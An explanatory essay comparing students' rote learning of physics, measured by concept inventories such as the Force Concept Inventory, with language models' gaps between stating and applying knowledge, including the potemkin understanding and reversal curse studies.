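Feynman examined one student or one class at a time, with questions he made up himself, so nobody could compare his results with those from another university. In the 1980s American physics teachers began to write standard tests for the same purpose. Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes of Arizona State University reported on one in 1985. They found that students start their first physics course with firm beliefs about why things move, and that ordinary teaching hardly changes those beliefs, whoever the teacher is.

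*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presented an improved test, which became the best known of its kind. The first version had 29 multiple-choice questions, and a 1995 revision has 30. The questions need no calculation and use everyday language, with trucks, balls and lifts in place of "a body of mass m". Such a test is called a concept inventory. Its wrong options, which the University of Maryland's *Evaluating Concept Learning* calls "malicious", are common human misconceptions. The test's designers took them from research into what students believe, including interviews.

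### A question of this kind

Teachers try to keep the real questions off the internet, so here is a new one in the same style.

A boy pushes a sledge across a frozen lake and lets go. It glides away in a straight line. Friction and air resistance are too small to matter. Which horizontal forces act on the sledge while it glides?

- (a) The force of the boy's push, which stays in the sledge at full strength.
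- (b) The force of the boy's push, which the sledge gradually uses up.
- (c) A forward force from the push and a smaller backward force from the sledge's mass.
- (d) None, so the sledge slows down.
- (e) None, so the sledge keeps the same speed.

The answer is (e). By Newton's first law, a body with no net force on it keeps its velocity.

A student who chooses (a) thinks of force as something a moving object contains, an idea that physicists before Galileo called impetus. This student would correctly predict that the sledge keeps its speed, so a question about the motion alone would not reveal the mistake. Option (b) is the more common form of the idea, in which impetus runs out, and it fits everyday experience because real sledges stop. Option (c) treats mass as a force that opposes motion, and assumes that the stronger force determines what happens. Someone who chooses (d) has noticed that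 nothing is pushing the sledge but still believes that motion needs a push. Any of these students might be able to recite the first law, but the question doesn't mention the law or use the words "inertia" or "net force", so students get none of the usual cues.

Hestenes and colleagues listed 28 such misconceptions and matched each to the wrong options that suggest it. They considered a student's errors more informative than the correct answers. They warned against relying on any single question, because students quite often chose the right option for a wrong reason. They wrote that a score is an upper limit on how much the student understands, except perhaps above 80 per cent. In their view, students who score below about 60 per cent cannot solve problems effectively, and those who reach 80 per cent think as Newton did.

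Hestenes also interviewed sixteen new graduate students in physics about the questions they had missed. Only two understood everything in the test. About a third of those who did not understand buoyancy could state Archimedes' principle but did not know that the upward force arises because pressure increases with depth.

### Harvard students and the light bulbs

Eric Mazur had taught introductory physics at Harvard since 1984. His students gave him good evaluations and did well on problems he considered difficult. According to his book *Peer Instruction* (Mazur, 1997), in 1990 he read Halloun and Hestenes's articles, which described students who could recite Newton's third law, that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other, but were sure that a heavy truck hits a light car with more force than the car hits the truck. He did not believe that the articles applied to his own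 class. Mazur gave his students the test, and one of them asked whether to answer as he had taught them or "by the way I think about these things".

The class did little better on it than on a midterm examination about much harder material. Mazur then began putting two problems on the same topic in one examination. In a pair from 1991, the conventional problem showed a circuit with two batteries and three resistors. Students had to find a current and a voltage by setting up and solving two equations. The conceptual problem showed three identical bulbs, A, B and C, connected in series to a battery, with an open switch wired across C. Students had to say how closing the switch would affect the brightness of the bulbs, the current and the power.

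The closed switch gives the current a path round C, so C goes out and the battery drives two bulbs instead of three. If each bulb has resistance R and the battery supplies a voltage V, the current rises from V/3R to V/2R, a factor of 3/2. The power in a bulb is proportional to the square of the current, so A and B each receive (3/2)² = 2.25 times as much power and become brighter. Over 40 per cent of the students thought that the current from the battery would stay the same, split in two at the junction and join up again.

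The class averaged 6.9 out of 10 on the conventional problem and 4.9 on the conceptual one, which most physicists would call the easier of the two. Of the students, 39 per cent did substantially worse on the conceptual problem and 9 per cent did substantially worse on the conventional one. Some got full marks on the conventional problem and zero on the conceptual one. Mazur saw the same pattern in many other pairs of problems that term, which matters because the problems in a single pair may differ in ways that have nothing to do with concepts. He concluded that students could pass by learning a procedure for each type of problem, without understanding the physics and without their teacher noticing.

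These students were not especially weak. The Harvard results that Mazur supplied for the 1992 article averaged 77 per cent, the highest of any university class in it. Scores in the regular course at Arizona State rose from 52 per cent before teaching to 63 per cent afterwards.

### Hake's survey

To compare courses whose students start at different levels, Richard Hake, a physicist at Indiana University, divided the improvement in a class's average score by the largest improvement it could have made. With both averages in per cent, the normalised gain is

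g = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

The Arizona State course had a gain of (63 − 52) / (100 − 52), or about 0.23. Scores in a high-school honours class that Wells taught rose from 42 to 78 per cent, a gain of 0.62.

Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from 62 courses with 6,542 students. Fourteen were traditional courses that relied on lectures, set laboratory exercises and examinations that reward standard procedures. Their average gain was 0.23, and all fell below 0.3. The other 48 made substantial use of what Hake called interactive engagement, in which students work on questions and get immediate feedback from one another and from teachers. These courses averaged 0.48. Mazur, for example, stops lecturing to pose a conceptual question, gives students a minute to answer it alone, and then has them try to convince their neighbours.

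Hake gathered the survey data by asking for it at meetings and on mailing lists, and he acknowledged that this favours outstanding courses, because teachers seldom publish poor results. Nobody assigned teachers to methods at random, so enthusiasm may explain part of the difference. But Hake wanted to know only whether interactive teaching can do much better than lecturing, and a sample of good courses is adequate for that question. Results that others published up to 2014 show the same advantage. The traditional courses are the most relevant to the complaint about recitation, because their students were passing ordinary physics examinations but made, on average, less than a quarter of the possible progress on questions about what the physics meant.

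### ChatGPT takes the inventory

In early 2023, Colin West, a physicist at the University of Colorado, gave the Force Concept Inventory to the chatbot ChatGPT. He tested it with two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4, and asked it to answer each question with a letter and a brief explanation.

The chatbot accepted only text at the time, so West had to describe the test's pictures without giving away the answers. One question shows a ball whirling on a string and asks which way it goes when the string breaks. The correct path is tangent to the circle, but using the word "tangential" would have let the model succeed by associating it with "circular motion". West instead wrote that the ball was moving north and gave the paths as compass directions. He left out seven questions whose pictures he could not describe fairly. *AI and the FCI* (West, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 got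 15 of the remaining 23 right and GPT-4 got 22. For a second study, *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (West, 2023), he described those seven pictures as well as he could and used all 30 questions. GPT-3.5 again got 15 right, and GPT-4 got 28. Among 415 of his own students tested at the end of a course, the median score was 56 per cent, and GPT-4's score was above the 96th percentile.

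West checked for contamination, the possibility that the models had seen the test during training. OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, but much of it was known to come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that anyone can search by site. West looked up the few sites most likely to hold solutions and found none of them in the archive. Many of the copies of the test he found online were scanned images, which a text collector would miss, and the solutions were usually separate from the questions. He concluded that the models had probably not seen the test.

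The check is reasonable but not conclusive, because it covers only the sites West thought of and one source of training text. The 1992 article lists the correct letter for each question in the original version, and Mazur's book prints the test with an answer key. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) counts 33 translations on PhysPort, the website that distributes the test to teachers. Hestenes and colleagues had warned that students can memorise the answers.

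The explanations are better evidence than the scores. GPT-3.5 correctly wrote that the ball on the string would fly off along a tangent, but then said that this direction was east because the ball was moving north, and that gravity would bend the path towards the west. It repeated the textbook rule but could not apply it to this case. GPT-4 answered that the ball would continue north because of its inertia. When West changed irrelevant details in some questions, such as replacing a boy with a steel ball with a girl with a rock, GPT-4's answers hardly varied, which makes it less likely that it had just memorised the wording.

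GPT-4 did worse when West asked questions in everyday language. He told it that he and his small son had been pushing toy vehicles off the dining table, and that his big truck had landed further away than his son's little car. He asked whether this was because the truck was bigger. GPT-4 replied that the heavier truck probably had more momentum and so travelled further. But both toys take the same time to fall, about 0.39 seconds from a table 75 centimetres high, and the distance is that time multiplied by the speed at the edge. The truck went further because it was moving faster. GPT-4 had correctly answered the inventory's question about two balls rolling off a table. West tried only three informal questions, and other people got better answers with other wordings, so this is an anecdote, though it closely resembles Feynman's story about the bay.

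### Newer models

Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, tested conventional problem solving on a much larger scale. They gave o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025 that works through a problem at length before answering, 1,203 problems from the textbook by Halliday, Resnick and Walker, five times each. Another model, GPT-5, marked the answers against the book's key, and the researchers found 14 errors in the 600 marks they checked. The accuracy of o4-mini was 0.90 overall, 0.96 on problems with text alone and 0.79 on those with pictures. It fell from 0.94 on problems the textbook labels easy to 0.84 on those it labels hard. In the chapter on motion along a straight line, the model solved every text problem on every attempt, but its accuracy on problems with pictures was 0.46.

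The book is famous and prints the answers to these problems, so some of them were probably in the training data. Mazur's students could also solve this kind of problem without understanding. Concept inventories are therefore a useful comparison. Polverini and Gregorcic (2025), in *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, had tested 15 models, including o4-mini, on screenshots of 102 questions from four inventories, ten times each. Almost all the questions had pictures. The best models were OpenAI's o3 with 76.2 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 75.8, and o4-mini scored 71.5. The best models scored higher than the average student who had taken a course.

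On electricity and magnetism, o4-mini scored 92 per cent on the inventory and 91 per cent on the textbook chapters, so it did not show the gap that Mazur found in his Harvard students. In optics the gap is wide, with 87 per cent on the textbook chapters, which also cover electromagnetic waves, and 40 per cent on an inventory about lenses, mirrors and the paths of light. This may have more to do with reading diagrams, which these models did badly, than with optics. The original optics inventory also asks students to choose a reason for each answer, which is the best protection against right answers for wrong reasons, but Polverini and Gregorcic left that part out.

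Models have kept improving on conventional problems. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports full marks on the theory exam of the International Physics Olympiad, and researchers now use research-level problems to find the limits of the best models. Earlier models made some errors that look like recitation. In relativity, the Lorentz transformation converts one observer's measurements of place and time into those of another observer in relative motion, and its inverse converts them back. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) describes early models that kept applying the standard form to a problem that needed the inverse, probably because textbooks print the standard form far more often.

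### Errors that people do not make

In the most recent comparison, *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), 267 first-year physics students, two Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered a new 21-question inventory about how motion looks to different observers. Because the test was new, the models are less likely to have seen its questions in training. All three models were almost perfect on a large share of the questions and beat the student average on most. On one question, however, about 84 per cent of the students were right, while GPT-5.2 was wrong every time because it misread the picture. On another, students and models all did badly, but the students' wrong answers were spread over several options while the models' mostly fell on one. Some of that clustering is expected, since asking one model many times is more like questioning one student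 repeatedly than testing a class.

When a model misreads a picture, the error may reveal little about its ability in physics, just as a student who has forgotten his glasses may still understand mechanics. But the inventory's designers had no reason to look for this type of error. They chose incorrect options that would attract people with particular false beliefs, so they assumed that any test-taker would make the kinds of mistakes people make. Researchers have since stated this assumption formally.

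An AI system's wrong answer can mislead testers when its errors arise differently from a student's. GPT-3.5 chose the path on which the ball curves away after its string breaks. Hestenes and colleagues would take that choice as a sign of a student's belief that objects trained to move in circles keep doing so. GPT-3.5's explanation didn't include that belief and relied only on gravity pulling towards the west. West found that almost all its wrong answers came with explanations that seemed random or contradicted themselves, whereas a student's mistake usually follows from a mistaken premise.

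Machine errors partly resemble human ones, as one would expect of systems that learn from human writing. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When the smallest model in the study erred, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 52 per cent of the time. The largest did so 59 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. A teacher who expected the most common student mistake would still have failed to predict about two in five of the largest model's errors.

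Hake noted that students who lack Newton's concepts may score below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, because the wrong options attract them so strongly. A high score is therefore good evidence that a student has the concepts. There is no such baseline for a language model, because the test's designers talked to students to learn which wrong answers would tempt them.

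## Why passing an exam made for people may mean less for a machine

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues formalised the assumption behind concept inventories and extended it to exams in general. They argued that a good exam needs only a few questions because human misunderstandings are few and predictable, but that a language model might misunderstand things in other ways.

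### Keystones and potemkins

In their account, a concept is a set of rules for sorting things, as the rules of the haiku sort poems. Let X be the set of all pieces of text that bear on the concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f: X → {0, 1}

which assigns 1 to the texts that somebody considers valid and 0 to the rest. Exactly one interpretation, written f*, is correct. F_h is the set of all interpretations that humans might have, including the correct one, and F_l is the corresponding set for large language models.

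An examiner can't ask about every text in X, but doesn't need to with a keystone. This is a small set S of texts chosen so that any human who misunderstands the concept would misjudge at least one of them. In symbols, if f belongs to F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*. The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any text would stop it from working.

In the table's invented example, the correct rule is the one schools often teach, that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Each row is an interpretation, with a 1 for every text it accepts.

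| Interpretation | "Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 5-8-5 poem | 7-5-5 poem | 4-6-4 poem about a frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule (f*) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who thinks any 17 syllables in three lines will do | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Language model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person who recites the definition but accepts any three lines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

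Suppose for now that people interpret "haiku" only in the ways shown in the first three rows. The definition by itself is then a keystone, because both people with a mistaken rule reject it, one as wrong and the other as too narrow. The 5-8-5 and 7-5-5 poems together form another keystone, since each exposes one of the two mistakes. The language model judges the definition and both poems correctly but then accepts a frog poem with too few syllables, perhaps because so many haiku are about frogs. Mancoridis and colleagues call the frog poem a potemkin, after the sham Potemkin villages. A potemkin is a question about a concept that a model gets wrong even though it answered the concept's keystone correctly.

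Potemkins cannot occur if F_l, the set of interpretations a model could have, equals F_h, the set a human could have. A model that answers the keystone correctly has some interpretation f in F_l. If the two sets are equal, f is also in F_h, so f = f* by the definition of a keystone. The argument still holds if F_l is only a subset of F_h, or if the keystone also rules out the interpretations that only models could have, but nobody has a list of what is in F_l.

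An exam score still has some value without this assumption. A model that gets 95 per cent of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95 per cent of similar questions right. But we need the assumption to draw conclusions about other tasks, such as inferring from a model's ability to define a haiku that it can write one.

### Whether a definition is a keystone for people

In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. The last row of the table shows the problem with this choice. A person who has memorised the definition but never counts syllables will get the definition right and then accept every poem. If such people exist, a definition isn't a keystone for humans either, although the pair of poems still is.

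Feynman's students and the candidate who defined diamagnetism had memorised physics without understanding it, and so had the American students who could state Newton's third law but not apply it to a truck and a car.

This objection does not refute the framework, because the framework leaves open which questions are keystones. But which questions are keystones depends on facts about people, and Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how people do on their tasks. They argued from selected examples of errors that a human who understood the concept would not make. These examples show that some of the models' errors are strange, but not how often people who can define a concept would fail the same tasks. The experiment can therefore show that a correct definition is weak evidence about a model, but not that it is stronger evidence about a person. An overview, *Agentic Large Language Models*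 (2026), nevertheless repeats the claim that models which have defined a rhyme scheme fail to apply it in ways that no human would.

### The experiment with 32 concepts

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because of what they have already spent on it. The other nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct.

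When a model had defined a concept correctly, they gave it three kinds of task:

- classifying: saying whether an example is a true instance of the concept
- generating: producing an instance that meets some extra conditions
- editing: changing or completing a text so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one

GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates its rhymes. But when it filled a gap in a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft", although it could tell that the two words do not rhyme. It also correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, but then gave an impossible length for the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, where any number between 5 and 9 would have been right.

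The published failure rates are 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (The proceedings version prints 0.44 for classifying, but the seven models' figures in the same table average 0.55.) The rates are not all on the same scale, because the researchers doubled the classification figures. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, and doubling makes guessing equal 1. So the models misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples, not 55 per cent.

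Only the classification figure is doubled, so the failure rates for generating and editing really are about 40 per cent. Some readers thought that the doubling exaggerated the problem, and one critic mistakenly halved all three figures to undo it, which gives about 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20. The table's caption mentions doubling only for classification, and the detailed results confirm this. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave one answer for each of the nine game theory concepts in the generating task and got all nine wrong, for a failure rate of 1.00 with a standard error of zero. If 1.00 were a doubled figure, the model would have got four and a half answers wrong, which is impossible.

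Some of these failures may have little to do with the concept. A task on a literary technique might ask for an example about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity", and a model that forgot the dialogue would fail. Some of the game-theory tasks would also be hard for a student who knew the definition. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, players choose their actions at random, with probabilities such that nobody would gain by changing them. One task is to invent a game in which Player 1 takes his first action with a given probability, say 0.3. Player 2 will only choose at random if her two actions pay her equally well on average. Let her first action pay a or c, depending on whether Player 1 takes his first or his second action, and let her second action pay b or d. Then

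0.3a + 0.7c = 0.3b + 0.7d

which holds, for example, when a = 7, b = 0, c = 0 and d = 3. Player 1's probabilities depend on Player 2's payoffs, which someone who has only learned the definition could easily miss.

The model may have to make all the payoffs of both players in a symmetric game different from one another. Taken literally, this condition is impossible to meet, because players who choose the same action in a symmetric game receive the same payoff.

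The marking is also uncertain for the psychological biases. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the majority view counted as correct, so a model could lose a mark for agreeing with a psychologist who was outvoted. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 9 per cent of the game-theory examples, where the answer can be worked out mathematically, and 41 per cent of the Reddit posts.

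Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that a definition is too small a keystone. In a further analysis, they required a model to define the concept and classify k examples correctly, then tested whether it could answer ten more questions of this kind. In the proceedings version, the share of concepts that passed rose from 0.19 with k = 0 to 0.40 with k = 4. They considered this a modest improvement, and it does show that a few correct applications don't guarantee the rest. But getting all ten right is a strict standard. A model with an independent 91 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would meet it only 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39 of the time. This analysis has no human figure for comparison either.

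### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent but mistaken interpretation, or it may have no stable interpretation at all. To find out which, the researchers had nine models write five true and five false instances of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, whether its own text was an instance. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time, giving an incoherence score of 0.22 (the score is again double the rate). GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no more consistent than random guessing.

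The explanation does not fit every model. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on only 2 per cent of its own examples but failed 39 per cent of the generation tasks. It may have been applying the wrong rule consistently, or failing to meet the extra conditions.

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a procedure that needs no human markers. They started with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering many school, university and professional subjects. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions and answered them, then rewrote each answer to include a subtle error. The same model graded both versions without being told which was which. The researchers expected it to accept the original answers and reject the altered ones, but its grades were the opposite 31 per cent of the time on average. They doubled this figure to 0.62 and described the result as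 a lower bound on the rate of potemkins.

They argued that the procedure can only underestimate the true rate. If a model marks its own answer wrong, either the answer or the mark is wrong, so the model has misunderstood something. But the procedure misses cases where the model gives a wrong answer and marks it right.

This argument shows that the models made mistakes, but it does not establish 0.62 as a minimum. Each disagreement guarantees one mistake, so 31 disagreements in 100 guarantee 31 mistakes, not 62. A model also has at least two chances to err before each disagreement, when it answers and when it grades. If it answers wrongly at a rate a and grades wrongly at a rate g, it can disagree with its original answers at a rate of up to a + g. Two error rates of about 15 per cent could therefore produce a disagreement rate of 31 per cent.

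A mistake is also not necessarily a potemkin. The model had instructions to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning. A grader so strict that it rejected everything would be right about all the altered answers and wrong about all the originals. Half its grades would then count as disagreements and the doubled rate would be 1, even if every original answer was perfect. A model would also raise the rate if it tried to insert an error, accidentally left the answer correct, and then graded it correctly.

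The paper's own example is a grading error that people could easily make. Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then invented a question in which "my dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers" and answered that the two speakers were third cousins. This is right, because the brothers are the speakers' great-grandfathers, so the brothers' parents are the speakers' great-great-grandparents. Claude nevertheless contradicted itself by marking the answer wrong.

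The two automatic measures also rank different models as worst. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most about their own examples, yet they have two of the three lowest rates in the grading procedure. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most consistent about its examples, but its rate of 0.66 is slightly worse than average. At least one of the measures must depend heavily on something other than how well a model understands concepts.

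### Knowing what someone believes

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) examined a similar gap using questions about theory of mind, psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. The benchmark has 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked each model whether Mary was aware of the mould, whether she would pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether this was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

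OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 98.5 per cent of the questions about what the characters knew, but only 64.4 per cent of those about what they would do and 40.0 per cent of those about whether their behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o scored 95.6, 49.5 and 15.3 per cent. A score far below 50 means that a model isn't guessing. It probably judges Mary's behaviour by what the reader knows instead of what she knows. The question about reasonableness is slightly ambiguous, since paying for mouldy crisps is a bad idea whether or not Mary knows about the mould, but the question about what she will do is not.

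Gu and colleagues say that people are more consistent across the three questions, a kind of comparison the potemkin study lacks. But their method of choosing stories favours people, because they started with 3,600 stories written by language models and kept only those for which three human annotators agreed that everything was as intended.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested whether models can close this gap with help. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, correctly identified what the characters knew 99.4 per cent of the time, but answered only 27.5 per cent of questions correctly when it had to predict or judge their behaviour. It scored 28.9 per cent on prediction alone. Reminding it of the character's state of mind raised this to 63.2 per cent, and a little additional training on an answered question raised it to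 69.7 per cent, so the model had some ability that it was not using. But the reminder and training together raised its combined score on prediction and judgement to only 51.7 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Giving it answered examples improved its predictions but lowered its judgement score from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent.

The size of the gap depends on how one measures it. Gu and colleagues had tested the same Llama model on the same stories and found scores of 88.1 per cent for knowledge, 38.5 for behaviour and 54.6 for judgement. The knowledge score is about 42 points above the average of the other two, whereas Saxena and colleagues found a gap of 72 points. On another benchmark, Saxena and colleagues found gaps of at most 8.5 points. They tested only models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and left open whether the gap persists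 in frontier models, the most capable of their time.

### Questions with something wrong in them

A test-taker can also fail to use what it knows by answering a question that it should reject. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected science questions with mistakes in them, mostly from students. One question concerns a test that sorts equal numbers of positive and negative cases. It gives the accuracy as 95 per cent, the precision (the share of cases flagged positive that really are) as 90 per cent, and the recall (the share of positive cases that the test flags) as 85 per cent, and asks for F1, a kind of average of precision and recall. The three figures cannot all be correct, but GPT-4 calculated an F1 of 0.874.

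The three figures cannot all be true. With 100 positive and 100 negative cases, a recall of 85 per cent means the test correctly flags 85 of the positive cases. If 90 per cent of the cases it flags are positive, it also flags about 9 negative cases by mistake and correctly passes the other 91. It is then right about 176 of the 200 cases, an accuracy of 88 per cent. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether the question had a problem, it replied that the figures were inconsistent.

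The researchers put 1,000 faulty questions to GPT-4 and three open models. When they asked only for an answer, GPT-4 pointed out the fault 34.9 per cent of the time and the others between 10 and 14 per cent. When they invited the models to say if something prevented a valid answer, the range rose to between 24.5 and 48.6 per cent. When they asked directly whether the question had an issue, the models found one between 75.2 and 95.0 per cent of the time.

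The last figures are less impressive than they look because every test question was faulty. A model that always answered yes would have scored 100 per cent, and the test could not have revealed false alarms. Some indirect evidence suggests that the models did have usable knowledge. Ahn and colleagues trained one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, on its own answers and its own verdicts about which questions were faulty. It then flagged 67.8 per cent of the faults without being warned to look for them, up from 10.8 per cent before the training. Its score on GPQA, a difficult science benchmark with sound questions, stayed at about 34 per cent, so it had not just learned to object to everything.

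It is also unclear how much of this gap is a failure to understand. Students who find an odd number in an exam question often assume a misprint and carry on, because they expect marks for an answer. For GPT-4, the researchers read 646 pairs of replies and attributed about 12 per cent of the failures to a preference for sounding helpful. But in about 35 per cent of the failures, the model did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible, much as a student might put numbers into a memorised formula.

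### Levels of understanding an algorithm

Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, used the same questions to examine students and language models. They divided understanding of an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for computing something, into five levels. One of their algorithms was Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. It divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger with the remainder, and repeats until nothing remains. For 24 and 15 the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the answer is 3. The levels, with examples, are:

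1. Carry out a simple case, such as 24 and 15.
2. Show every step of a harder case, such as 462 and 948. (The remainders are 24, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6.)
3. Write a program that works for any two numbers.
4. Explain the method to someone who struggles with division, or find an example with a given property, such as the number below 55 that takes the most steps when paired with 55. (It is 34.)
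5. Reason about changes, for example by deciding whether doubling the larger number always adds divisions. (It does not: 3 and 2 take two divisions, but 6 and 2 take one.)

A fixed script could pass the first three levels. The students' average scores fell steadily from the first question to the fifth, and doctoral students did better than undergraduates on the last two, as one would expect if the levels measure depth of understanding. GPT-4 scored higher than the undergraduates on the last three questions and close to the doctoral students overall, but it did worse than the doctoral students on the fifth. The results include only 23 students, after the researchers removed those who said they didn't understand the algorithm or left most of the survey blank.

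Students were better at carrying out the algorithm than at writing code for it, and the reverse was true of the GPT models. An examiner who assumed that anyone able to program the method could also work through an example would usually be right about these students but wrong more often about the models. Mancoridis and colleagues' framework predicts this if F_l differs from F_h, and in this case there are human results to compare with.

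The clearest difference involved the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which finds how much can flow through a network of pipes with limited capacities. It repeatedly looks for a route with room to spare and sends as much along it as will fit. Reid and Vempala asked for a network in which the algorithm would do this exactly six times. A simple answer has six separate routes from start to end. Six of nine students described this network, and the other three did not try. No GPT model produced a network that needed six routes in any trial, although GPT-4 could explain the algorithm well. The students probably saw the answer without running the algorithm, which is close to de Regt's idea of recognising the consequences of a theory without exact calculation.

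*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) describes another difference between people and language models. People who cannot think of a word usually know that they can't, and can often give its first letter or reject wrong suggestions. Language models tend to give a fluent wrong answer instead.

### Results on newer models

GPT-5, which Gu and colleagues tested, is the most capable model in the studies described so far that compare what models can state with what they can use. Newer models have since overtaken it. Two studies from late 2026 include more recent models, but they test whether a model can use a definition it has just read, not one it has produced from memory.

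In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) tested AI models on 500 pairs of problems about family relationships. The problems in each pair had the same logical structure, but one used ordinary words, such as those for family members, and the other used invented words with explicit definitions. Qwen3.8-27B, an open Chinese model, scored 35.6 percentage points higher with the ordinary words. For the larger Qwen3.8-Max, the difference was only 5.4 points. Allowing models to reason for longer before answering could also reduce the gap substantially, so Pashby concluded that it was not a fixed inability.

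*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested GPT-6-astra, which is close to the best public models, along with GPT-5.6-terra and a DeepSeek model. The questions were about documents such as contracts, which often give familiar words special meanings. In the contract tests, a model could get a question wrong without the definition and right after reading it. An explanation that a model drafted from the source document worked nearly as well as the original definition, with a result of 95 per cent, compared with only 71 per cent for one based on what the model already knew. The models' errors came mainly from not having the definition, unlike those of Feynman's students.

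## Asking for the same knowledge with a different cue

Feynman's students knew Brewster's law but could not recall it when the cue was sunlight reflecting on a bay. He asked who would employ such a student when a book gives the same answers and does not need to be fed. A language model can also recall a fact when asked one way but not another. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly what it had read about those facts.

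### The reversal curse

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often cannot do this. The researchers invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and gave OpenAI's GPT-3 extra training on 30 facts stated with the name first and 30 with the description first. Each fact came in 30 wordings. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that such statements can be reversed.

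When the training text put the description first, GPT-3 gave the right name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the text put the name first, it scored 50.0 per cent in the trained order and zero in reverse. The researchers also checked whether the model had learned these reversed facts even faintly, and found that it had not. Given a description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than the name of another invented celebrity.

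A model can easily conclude that B is A when the question itself states "A is B", so faulty logic doesn't explain its reversal failures. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* reports controlled experiments from 2026 that separated word order from the meaning of inverse relations (such as parent and child), and it attributes the failures to word order.

This is less surprising given how models learn. Training on "A is B" makes the model more likely to produce B after A, but doesn't reward it for producing A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model that stores its facts in one grid of numbers. One block of the grid leads from A to B and another from B to A. Training only on "A is B" fills the first block and leaves the second at zero.

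*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test has to use facts that remain true when reversed. A whale is a mammal, but a model that answered "a whale" when asked what a mammal is would be wrong.

Berglund and colleagues also asked about real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79 per cent of the time. Given a parent it had named correctly, it could identify the famous child only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts at each. This is weaker evidence than the test with invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same pattern. The researchers did not test human subjects. People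 also find backward recall harder, as in reciting the alphabet from Z, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as extreme as the one in GPT-3.

### Biographies of invented people

In the celebrity experiment, thirty wordings of each fact did not help the model to reverse it. An experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) suggests why. Allen-Zhu and Li made up 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. The sentences always came in the same order: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. Anya Briar Forger, for instance, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

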